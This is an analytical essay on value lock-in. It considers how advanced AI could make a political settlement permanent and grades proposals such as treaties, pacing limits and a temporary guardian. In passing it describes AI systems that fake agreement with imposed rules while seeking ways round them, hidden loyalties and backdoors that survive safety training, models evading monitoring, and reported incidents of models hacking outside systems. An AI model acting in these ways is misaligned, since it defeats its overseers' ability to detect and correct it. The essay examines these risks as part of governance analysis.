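### An AI-enforced constitution

The clearest example starts with a power that dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. Suppose the twelve member states of the imaginary agency have become that power, and they write the agency's over-broad rule against research on dangerous viruses into a permanent charter. They also have *AGI* (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. MacAskill, following Finnveden and his co-authors, describes four steps they could take.

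People who wanted to make a charter permanent could train an AI system to understand it and to have its enforcement as a goal. In the past, people have often corrected a constitution without amending it, by interpreting it differently. In 1896 the United States Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 a new set of judges held that segregated public schools violated the same amendment. A trained system could keep applying the first interpretation forever. As *AGI and Lock-in* points out, writing stores too little for anyone to work out what the Bible's authors would have thought about a new technology, but people could ask a stored mind.

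This step needs a solution to the *alignment problem*, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Nobody has solved it yet. Finnveden and his colleagues think that solving an easier version would be enough, because the system need not be cleverer than a person and small departures from the intended goal may not matter. Its makers could also take years to examine it, because a dominant power can forbid competitors. *Against Coercion* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that an imposed constitution is unlikely to hold, because an advanced system able to respond to reasons would treat such rules as outside constraints, pretend to share them and look for a way round them. This may be wrong about systems whose motives people design from the start. Even if it is right, it doesn't help the virus researchers much, since Finnveden and his colleagues expect that a world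 which kept building powerful AI without solving alignment would probably end up under the control of misaligned systems, which nobody could correct either.

Next, the member states give the system power to enforce the charter. The system might govern directly, or every military and police machine might obey the charter, watch for anyone building machines that don't, and refer unclear cases to the central system. Soldiers could then no longer correct a mistake by refusing orders. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Machines that obeyed the charter would have stormed the building. This step assumes that the machines can do every job the state needs to survive, including running its power stations, and that nobody else has an army to match them.

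Ordinary rebellion would also become harder, because the state could afford to watch everyone. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that in 2022, hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year. Computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. If the price fell a hundredfold, one full-time artificial watcher for each of eight billion people would cost about $7 trillion a year, less than a tenth of current world output. A dominant government could probably manage with much less, since it would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival force or escaping into space.

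The third step is to store copies of the system in many places, which protects it against accidents and attacks. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of developing a fault at a given point in the charter, and the system follows the majority. The chance that most copies are wrong at that point is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. Each extra pair makes the chance many times smaller, provided the faults are independent. An earthquake would damage every copy in one building, so the copies have to be far apart, and somebody has to replace any that fail.

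Engineers call this *error correction*, but it differs from the kind Popper wanted. The engineers' technique would restore the virus rule perfectly whenever a fault damaged it, even though the rule itself was a mistake.

Finally, the system's keepers periodically reload the original version and have it check the systems now doing the work. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution in place of the Supreme Court. Consulting the original prevents the gradual change in which later officials drop what the founders insisted on. AI systems might change in the same way, because they have to keep learning to be useful. If their values are tied to the rest of their thinking, as human values seem to be, new knowledge could shift those values.

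Finnveden and colleagues suggest how an institution could prevent this. It could wake many copies of the original, describe a new problem to each in a different order, and see whether they agree. Versions that have learned little could supervise those that have learned a lot. If a line of argument kept changing the systems' views, the institution could forbid them to think about it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technology. In the example, a copy of the original would hear the vaccine researchers' evidence, notice that it tended to weaken loyalty to the rule, and report it as a hazard.

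The checks work only if the original can understand a world that has changed, and if the testers are at least as capable as what they test. Some situations are also impossible to rehearse, and a disloyal system could wait for one. Better tools for reading a system's internal workings might make up for what can't be rehearsed, though nobody knows how well they will work on more complex systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at guarantees the United States might give that its AI won't help it trample on other countries. It considers a system that refuses to help build any successor lacking the same guarantee. The paper presumes that steering behaviour across many generations of AI would be even harder than steering one system, which is already hard. It also notes a conflict with safety. Engineers usually want to be able to change a powerful system's goals in case they got them wrong,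 and this mechanism would deliberately remove that ability.

How much of this could be built is uncertain. *AGI and Lock-in* presents its arguments about storing information and surviving disruption as solid, and those about alignment and drift as somewhat less so. Its most confident claim is that a civilisation could stay the same for millions of years if it were willing to stagnate on Earth. The paper also gives a better than even chance that a society could last for trillions of years, leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens. These claims are mainly about what a determined power could do once it had AGI, rather than whether any power would do it.

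A country could take the same steps within its own borders, and two countries could use them to bind each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions irrevocable commitments to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even where retaliation would hurt the country retaliating. Such a commitment might prevent a war, but if a faulty sensor falsely detected an attack, no one could call off the retaliation.

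### Death, disloyalty and foreign rivals

A ruler with no interest in constitutions could get much the same result by removing the ordinary causes of political change one at a time.

Death is the most reliable limit on a dictator's rule. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor had denounced him. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also let a human ruler live indefinitely.

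The historical evidence on how much a ruler's death matters is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Both could be right, since most dictators lose power for other reasons before they would die of old age. A longer life would matter far more to a dictator whose army could not desert, and advanced AI might provide both the longer life and the loyal army.

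Human supporters can change their minds, so regimes have always had to work to keep them loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that a regime could make AI supporters permanently loyal much more easily than human ones. MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approved of him, and might not need secret police or any other coercion. In such a population, nobody would notice a mistake, which is the subject of the first of the six questions.

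Designed successors could also do harm without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances when older scientists die and a younger generation takes over. If morality advances in the same way, well-meaning parents would stop its progress by giving their children exactly their own values. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill's example is a religious zealot who chooses to become unshakeably certain, after which no evidence could change his mind. This would affect only him if he had no power over others and did not live forever.

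Foreign rivals have ended many regimes that nobody at home could remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Rivals can also correct a government without fighting. According to Caplan, Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. A single world government would face no invasion, and its citizens would have no other country to compare it with, so they would find its failures harder to recognise and correct.

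Several independent powers could also become permanent, if each could easily defend what it held. MacAskill thinks this might happen in space. Suppose nobody can profitably attack a star system that somebody else has settled. Whoever claims it first can then keep it, so the rule for making claims determines the distribution of nearly all resources from then on. First come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Lawyers might draft such a rule hastily to suit a few mining companies. A settlement rush could follow soon after an explosion in AI capabilities, because the sun emits enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to galaxies beyond. That calculation rests on known physics, but the idea that defenders of star systems would have the advantage is a guess. On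 Earth, new weapons have always ended such advantages in time.

### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

A ruler doesn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes leaders of a new world government who are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, then use those 20 years to prepare for another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, after the speed a rocket needs to avoid falling back to Earth.

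If a ruler's first period in power lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, the first three add up to 70 years and the first ten to 10,230. Longer periods alone don't make power permanent. A ruler with a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, chance of getting through ten periods, and that chance keeps falling towards zero as periods are added. If each period also halves the risk in the next, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent and so on, the ruler's chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent. An assessor should therefore check whether each extension of a ruler's term lowers the risk of losing power in the next.

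The point of no return might come long before anyone could build a system to enforce a charter for ever. Suppose a government will have the full technology for permanent rule in 10 years, but after 4 years it will be secure enough that nobody can stop it from getting there. The time to lock-in is then 4 years rather than 10. If correcting a mistake takes 3 years on average, the simple model gives a 57 per cent chance that correction comes before lock-in, compared with 77 per cent if lock-in is dated to year 10.

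The early steps may look reasonable, even to the people taking them. Finnveden and colleagues note that a group can increase stability a little at a time and put off deciding exactly what to preserve. AGI could also speed up events so much that people live through many wars and upheavals in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to survive would then have a motive to make society more stable, and once they had built the means to do so, keeping it stable for a few more centuries might take little extra effort. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, MacAskill puts the chance that a very rapid rise in AI capabilities will start within ten years at over one in three.

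Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that a society which rejects lock-in leaves later generations free to choose it, while one which chooses lock-in for even a few years may never get out. If the chance of choosing it were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of choosing it at least once in a thousand years would be 63 per cent. A constant yearly chance is a strong assumption, since a society could learn to guard against the danger, though it would have to keep doing so every year.

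### Models that nobody can recall

Permanent dictatorship needs technology that does not exist yet, but AI companies already publish model weights that they can't take back. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove the model's safeguards, whereas a company that only sells access over the internet can still block dangerous uses.

The time available to stop a release can be short. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot began offering its model Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Outsiders had at most twelve days to test the model, find any reason not to publish the weights, and persuade Moonshot. The weights came out on 4 November.

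Governments have a little longer if they start when the first closed model with the same abilities comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time between each major open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Most earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days.

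Suppose a company releases a closed AI model with an ability that governments would have wanted to keep from the public, and governments take a year on average to notice and agree on restrictions. If a downloadable AI model with the same ability follows after 3 months on average, governments have a 20 per cent chance of acting in time under the simple model. If the average gap is 6 months, the chance is 33 per cent. The restrictions would also have to bind companies in both China and the United States.

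The lag depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, another Epoch analysis, found a longer gap for cybersecurity. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones, so public tests may make open models look closer than they are. Raschka adds that companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release anything. If a company warned the government at that stage, the government would have more time to respond. All of these lags are too short for a legislature working at its normal speed.

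Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but it isn't necessarily lock-in, because society can correct the consequences if it adapts faster than people can misuse the model. Epoch's Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that one downloadable model could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Nobody can take that ability back, but the browser's makers can make it less useful to attackers by shortening the wait for updates. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought that the rush of people and money into repairing software looked like the system working, although the specialists doing it were under strain. Adapting would be much harder if a model helped people make a new disease.

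Open weights also make some kinds of lock-in less likely, because a company or state can't easily monopolise what anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for openness on these grounds, comparing AI to the early web, which one company tried to control. It records that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. A government could still ban them later, but the ban would apply only to later models, so if declining was a mistake, each new release makes part of it permanent.

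### Reasons to doubt permanence

So far, no regime has lasted forever, and most complicated things that people build decay. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values or control of the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change greatly. Software has no natural lifespan, but it "consistently rots". Immortal beings could also keep competing with each other indefinitely. Hanson doubts that AI systems will store their values in a separate part that learning doesn't change, or that one system or organisation will get far enough ahead to take over suddenly. He thinks that even a power that ruled the Earth for ages would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

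Hanson has better evidence about the past because he can point to actual firms and programs, while the other side reasons about machines that nobody has built. Karnofsky admits that his treatment of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy". Those who think lock-in is possible reply that the causes of past change may not persist. MacAskill compares the situation to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. The reply is somewhat persuasive because these writers name specific causes of past change, such as death and mutiny, and describe how technology could remove each one. It would be stronger if anyone had shown a learning system keeping its values through many generations of successors.

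Hanson's objection that institutions rot is stronger against a lasting empire that keeps changing than against a stagnant one. Software rots mostly because its surroundings change, as operating systems are updated and people forget how the old code worked. An institution that kept learning and inventing would face the same problem. One that stopped all change could avoid much of it, and this is the kind that Finnveden and colleagues are most confident could last. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson warned that global governance might make the whole world system decay faster. A collapse would end the lock-in but do terrible harm. He later conceded in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values.

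Karnofsky considers competition between societies the hardest cause of change to remove, since even a government in complete control at home can be attacked from abroad. Competition might end if one power got far enough ahead, if the great powers divided up space between them, or if defence became much easier than attack. If it continued, the outcome could still be predictable, because the most aggressive and hardest-working beings might gradually crowd out the rest. That outcome would then be impossible to correct, even without anyone in charge. Karnofsky's third possibility is a world that stays open, perhaps because people have deliberately protected its variety.

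Much of this dispute is about whether a mistake could last millions or billions of years, but the error-correction test doesn't require it to last that long. Soviet communism lasted 74 years, and millions of people died before anyone could remove it. If an AI-enforced charter kept the virus rule in place for two centuries and then decayed, as Hanson would expect, everyone a vaccine could have saved in the meantime would already have died. The sceptics give good reasons to doubt that a bad settlement would last for millions or billions of years, but much weaker reasons to think it would end within the lifetime of anyone who had objected to it.

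MacAskill's book proposed that humanity should limit competition between cultures and, if necessary, spend centuries debating its values before doing anything irreversible. The book acknowledged the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson's most practical warning is that a body powerful enough to restrain every nation during the debate could also decide its outcome. He thinks MacAskill underestimated this danger.

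## Comparing the main proposed AI settlements

Hanson's warning about a body strong enough to restrain every nation applies to some AI proposals much more than to others. Most proposals are versions of six arrangements: companies competing under national law, a single national project, a project shared by several states, a treaty that halts work on superintelligence, limits that rise in steps as safety improves, and a temporary guardian who seizes control and promises to hand it back. People usually argue about which of these would best prevent a catastrophe. Someone applying the error-correction test also has to ask who could undo each arrangement if it proved to be a mistake, and how long they would be able to.

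### Competing companies under national law

The United States more or less has this arrangement already, and its main advantage is that people can compare models. With several companies selling them, the vaccine researchers held up by the imaginary agency's virus rule could try the same work on another company's model and switch if it went faster. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November 2026 statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, defends competition on similar grounds, saying that it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

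Competition does much less to correct a mistake that every company is making at once. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the pact calls for four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluation and independent supervision by a board. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but the standards are voluntary. A company can therefore overrule an evaluator who finds its model dangerous.

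Basu adds that the New York Times reported that same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. So someone had noticed the danger in time, but the people who judged the warnings were the ones who would have had to slow down.

A law could supply what the accord lacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs, must slow down so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation. Three would mainly help outsiders find mistakes: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. The other two would give people longer to correct mistakes, through a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking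 over its own improvement and a general pacing of the most advanced work. Anthropic has already let some evaluators in, but a company that admits them by choice can also ask them to leave, so they will be a much stronger check once a law requires them.

Amodei also relies on what he calls a race to the top, in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new hires who turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's practices decided it, and he says the companies then take more interest in those practices. This probably encourages companies to publish safety research, but it is less likely to persuade one to give up a lead. Amodei concedes that a company that stays ahead to set an example also speeds up everyone else.

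One company's lead could become irreversible. Suppose a company is three months ahead, and its AI systems triple the speed of its research while its rivals continue at their usual pace. Over the next twelve months, it makes three years of progress at the old pace while they make one, so its lead grows to two years and three months. After that, customers have nowhere else to go for comparable work, and the government that regulates the company may depend on it.

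### One national project

A single national project has the clear line of responsibility that Popper liked in two-party government. If it goes wrong, voters know whose project it was. Its leaders could also pause it for six months without losing customers to a domestic competitor. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

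The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for correcting mistakes. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else carried on. Harry Truman, who became vice-president in January 1945, learned the details only after he became president in April. Historians still argue about whether continuing was a mistake, but the public could not debate it at the time because they did not know about the project.

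A national AI project would probably keep many of the same secrets, so outsiders would struggle to find its errors. Enforcement would also be weak if the project's own systems had taken over much of the work of officials, police and soldiers, because those systems might obey whoever runs the project and ignore a court or legislature. The situation becomes irreversible once the head of government no longer needs anyone who might refuse orders.

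### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They identify three dangers: AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader, they might have secret loyalties, or a few people might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

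A coup has normally needed many people, any of whom might report it. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7 per cent. If AI systems replace all but ten of them, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

A single project gives its leaders exclusive access to the most capable model from the start, and no rival has a model good enough to help inspect it. Competition offers some protection while the companies' models are similarly capable, but armies, ministries and police forces may all buy from the same few suppliers. A chief executive who hid a loyalty in one popular model could compromise all of them at once, and if that model helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a language model can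 keep a hidden behaviour through standard safety training, although the behaviour was crude and they had put it there deliberately. A hidden loyalty subtle enough to be useful in a coup would be harder to build, and perhaps harder to find.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the strongest systems. A government could also buy AI systems from several companies, so that the army does not depend on the same model as the police who might have to arrest its officers.

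Dividing power like this makes it easier to remove a bad ruler but can make it harder to correct a shared mistake. Suppose five companies each have an 80 per cent chance of acting on good evidence, independently of the others. If any one of them can expose a coup, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 per cent. If all five have to slow down before a race becomes safe, the chance that they all do is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, and a law could make all five slow down together. Without such a law, having rivals gives each company a good excuse to keep racing.

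### A project shared by several states

The twelve-state agency is an arrangement of this kind. Supporters often cite the model of Intelsat, the consortium through which many countries ran communications satellites from 1964. Plotters would need accomplices in several countries, and governments that pay for a project have a reason to monitor it.

International bodies can also lose their leaders peacefully. In December 1998 Paul van Buitenen, an auditor at the European Commission, gave a member of the European Parliament a dossier on fraud and favouritism at the Commission. A committee of independent experts examined the charges and reported on 15 March 1999. All the commissioners resigned that day rather than wait for Parliament to dismiss them, and stayed on as caretakers until a new Commission took over in September. The correction took about three months and involved an insider who noticed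 the problem, independent experts who judged it, and a parliament with the authority and readiness to act.

The Commission had no army and no data centres, and the twelve-state council could not enforce its order against a host country that sided with the staff. This remains the weakest point of any shared project whose equipment is in one place. The founders of such a project could spread the data centres over several countries and make the system run only when several members supply a key, but they would have to do so early. Once the agency or its host no longer needs the other members' money, chips and staff, those members can no longer gain leverage by withholding them.

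### A treaty that halts superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely be a catastrophe. Four members of its governance team drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be built safely, which might take decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Companies could keep using the AI they already have.

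The draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be forbidden. That ceiling is low enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. To make cheating difficult, states would move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, into monitored buildings. MIRI's *Summary* puts the price of a cluster that size at roughly $500,000 and compares it to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

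Two bodies run the treaty. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, watches training runs and updates the thresholds. An Executive Council appoints the technical body's head, sets its budget and can veto its decisions. The Council at first consists only of the United States and China, and it decides unanimously. Scher and colleagues keep it small because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to approve.

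The treaty's main attraction is that it would give people more time to correct mistakes. If it moved lock-in from 2 years away to 20, the chance of correcting a mistake that takes 3 years to fix would rise from 40 to 87 per cent in the simple model.

Correction is most likely to fail at the Council, because its decisions must be unanimous. Suppose engineers discover a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing. The head of the technical body can lower the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ that day, but an emergency change lasts at most thirty days without the Council's approval. If China suspects that the new ceiling is a trick to hold back its laboratories, it can withhold its vote, and the old ceiling returns.

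Leaving the ceiling unchanged also has consequences, because better methods would let developers achieve more within it. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run at the limit after five years would achieve as much as one 243 times larger would today. The draft therefore restricts research into such methods, but that research is easier to hide than a data center.

Disputes are another problem. As MIRI summarises the draft, the Council approves short-notice inspections and confirms violations. Unless the full rules make an exception for the accused, either superpower could block a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own spies, which the draft expects both to use, and on remedies that run from sanctions to targeted military action. Those remedies might well deter cheating, but if they didn't, correcting a violation could require violence.

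The treaty could also be too strict or last too long. The technical body keeps the details of its model tests secret by default and controls research that might show the ceiling is unnecessary. It can allow special training runs for safety or medicine, which helps. But a fundamental change requires both Council members to agree, and one of them might by then prefer to keep things as they are. A dissatisfied state can withdraw, but only after twelve months, during which the others may take away its means of building superintelligence.

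This agreement has two points of no return. The first comes when someone can build a dangerous system on hardware too small or too scattered for inspectors to find. The second comes when the Council members control the world's chips, have inspectors everywhere, and can no longer be forced to give up either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the current AI race creates more.

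### Limits that rise in steps

Altman and Brockman want to keep building AI, but they propose that companies agree on limits to how far it may exceed people, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The proposal is piecemeal and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go further, which would be a large change from current practice. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

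They did suggest a yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed earlier in November. It is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. Then:

Log-perplexity = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

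*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score −ln(0.5), or 0.69.

Perplexity has an advantage for anyone trying to act in time. It measures *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text, so a company knows the score before the second stage has made the model useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own scores on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he agrees that perplexity helps to forecast how strong a model will be, but he thinks it has three faults as the basis for a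 limit.

A limit on perplexity misses the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than its o3, but Anthropic's index of overall ability puts GPT-4.5 at 137 and o3 at 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining scores in OpenAI's graph hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models.

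Kaplan argues that companies could also cheat easily, by changing how they train so that the score gets worse but the model does not. He also thinks that a company that can't do more pretraining will do more reinforcement learning, and that this is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related worry that companies held at a limit would spend the time finding better ways to train.

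Even honest companies would have trouble comparing scores. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln(probability) add up to 90 for each. The score is this total divided by the number of tokens, so a model that divides the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.69, while one that divides it into 180 scores 0.50 and looks far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, provided everyone used the same passage.

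Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead suggest measuring the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent. They think auditors could reduce the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to deceive them. A company with better ideas could still get more out of its 20 per cent, so this measure is imperfect too. Several imperfect measures together would be harder to cheat than any one of them.

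A better standard for judging settlements would not provide a way to enforce them. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and a company is unlikely to do that often if its rivals don't. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the American government could start by slowing American companies, without waiting for China. It argues that this would slow Chinese companies too, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less advanced.

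The first limit has to take effect before anyone builds the model it is meant to prevent. While that model exists only in one company's data centre, the company can still delete it. If somebody steals it or rivals build their own, agreeing on the limit afterwards will not undo that.

### A temporary guardian

All these arrangements need enough people to agree in time, and someone who thought they would not might act alone. Suppose a company reaches superintelligence a few months ahead of everyone else and believes, perhaps rightly, that the next group to get there will lose control of it. The company disables its rivals' data centres, takes over the chip supply, and announces that it will rule until the danger has passed and then step down.

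If the rivals really were about to kill everyone, ten years under a guardian would be better by this standard, because people would survive and could still correct their mistakes afterwards. Popper himself allowed a use of force without general consent. In *The Open Society*, he held that violence was justified under a tyranny that made peaceful reform impossible, if its only aim was to bring about a democracy. He also feared that prolonged violence would produce another strongman. The guardian claims a similar exception, but he would overthrow governments that people can already remove.

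An imposed settlement can pass the error-correction test if people can undo it now, and a bad beginning does not by itself prevent that. For example, a guardian would pass if somebody could peacefully dismiss it. In the usual version of this proposal, however, the only assurance that anyone could do so is the guardian's own promise.

Britain made such a promise in Egypt. It invaded in 1882, and in January 1883 its foreign secretary, Lord Granville, told the other powers that British troops would leave as soon as the country was stable enough for Egypt's ruler to keep his authority. Britain itself decided whether that condition was met. British governments repeated the promise dozens of times, and some ministers apparently meant it, but the last troops of the garrison did not leave until June 1956.

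No one can show that a guardian has broken a promise to leave "when it is safe", because he decides what is safe. He is also badly placed to judge, since he can't find out whether other people could now handle advanced AI without letting them try, which he forbids. Suppose he puts the chance of extinction after a handover at 2 per cent. He may sincerely refuse to take such a terrible risk. But the risk will never reach zero, and most of the harm from his staying falls on other people, so he can refuse for the same reason every year.

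A ruler who seizes the world and promises to give up power later may die before he does so, or his staff may talk him out of it. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that he or a successor decides to stay for good, the promise has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. If each extension of his rule also makes the next one safer for him, he may reach lock-in escape velocity, where his rule becomes permanent without his ever having decided that it should. And someone who would seize the world because he trusts his own judgement is unlikely to doubt it quickly.

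To make the promise credible, someone else has to judge when the guardian must leave and be able to make him go. The United Nations administration of East Timor shows roughly how this can work. From October 1999 the administrator had full legislative and executive power, but his mandate had an end date and the Security Council decided whether to extend it. Member states supplied the money and troops, so an administrator who refused to leave would soon have had no soldiers. East Timor became independent in May 2002. It was an easier case, since its people had already voted for independence and nobody in charge had much reason to stay.

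An AI guardian would need to depend on others in the same way. For example, several states might hold keys that must be used every ninety days to keep the guardian's data centres running, and also control the factories that could make replacements. The states would need this control before the guardian took over and would have to be able to keep it afterwards. If the guardian could seize the factories or make the data centres ignore the keys, the check would depend on the guardian's promise not to do so.

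A guardian strong enough to stop every rival everywhere could probably ignore whoever is meant to dismiss him, so one who can be dismissed may be too weak to do the job. A guardian who controls only large-scale AI training might avoid this problem. But states strong enough to remove him could probably have enforced a treaty instead. His only justification for acting without them would then be his own claim that there was no time, which could be true.

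### Correctability and consent

People can consent to a settlement that nobody can correct. Suppose 80 per cent of voters in all twelve member states approve the permanent AI-enforced charter in honest referendums. The charter still fails the test, because neither they nor later generations can change it. Popper's rule that no majority may abolish the means of removal is meant for this case.

A settlement imposed by outsiders can still be open to correction. American officials drafted Japan's postwar constitution in about a week in February 1946, while their army occupied the country. For decades, the Japanese have been able to amend it peacefully, by a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament and a majority in a referendum. They have never done so, which may mean that they came to approve of it or just that a two-thirds vote is hard to get.

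Consent is also a matter of degree. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join their treaty willingly once they understand the danger, but would impose sanctions on reluctant ones if necessary. Their draft permits force, as a last resort, against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. To a country with no seat on the Council, this could look much like guardianship by two countries.

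If people can't have both consent and correctability at once, correctability seems the better one to secure first, since a population that can change its settlement can still give or refuse consent later. This is a reason to prefer a correctable settlement among those on offer, but it doesn't justify imposing one. Imposing a settlement wrongs the people who had a right to decide, and the people imposing it are the same ones claiming that consent was out of reach. Ignoring people also makes mistakes harder to find, since those who were never asked may know what is wrong with the plan.

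### Grades for the six arrangements

Each grade in the table is a judgement about how the arrangement would work if people set it up roughly as its supporters describe. Under the stricter rule that a link counts as missing until somebody has seen it work, most grades would be "poor". Adding the grades up would be misleading, because one broken link can stop a correction however good the others are.

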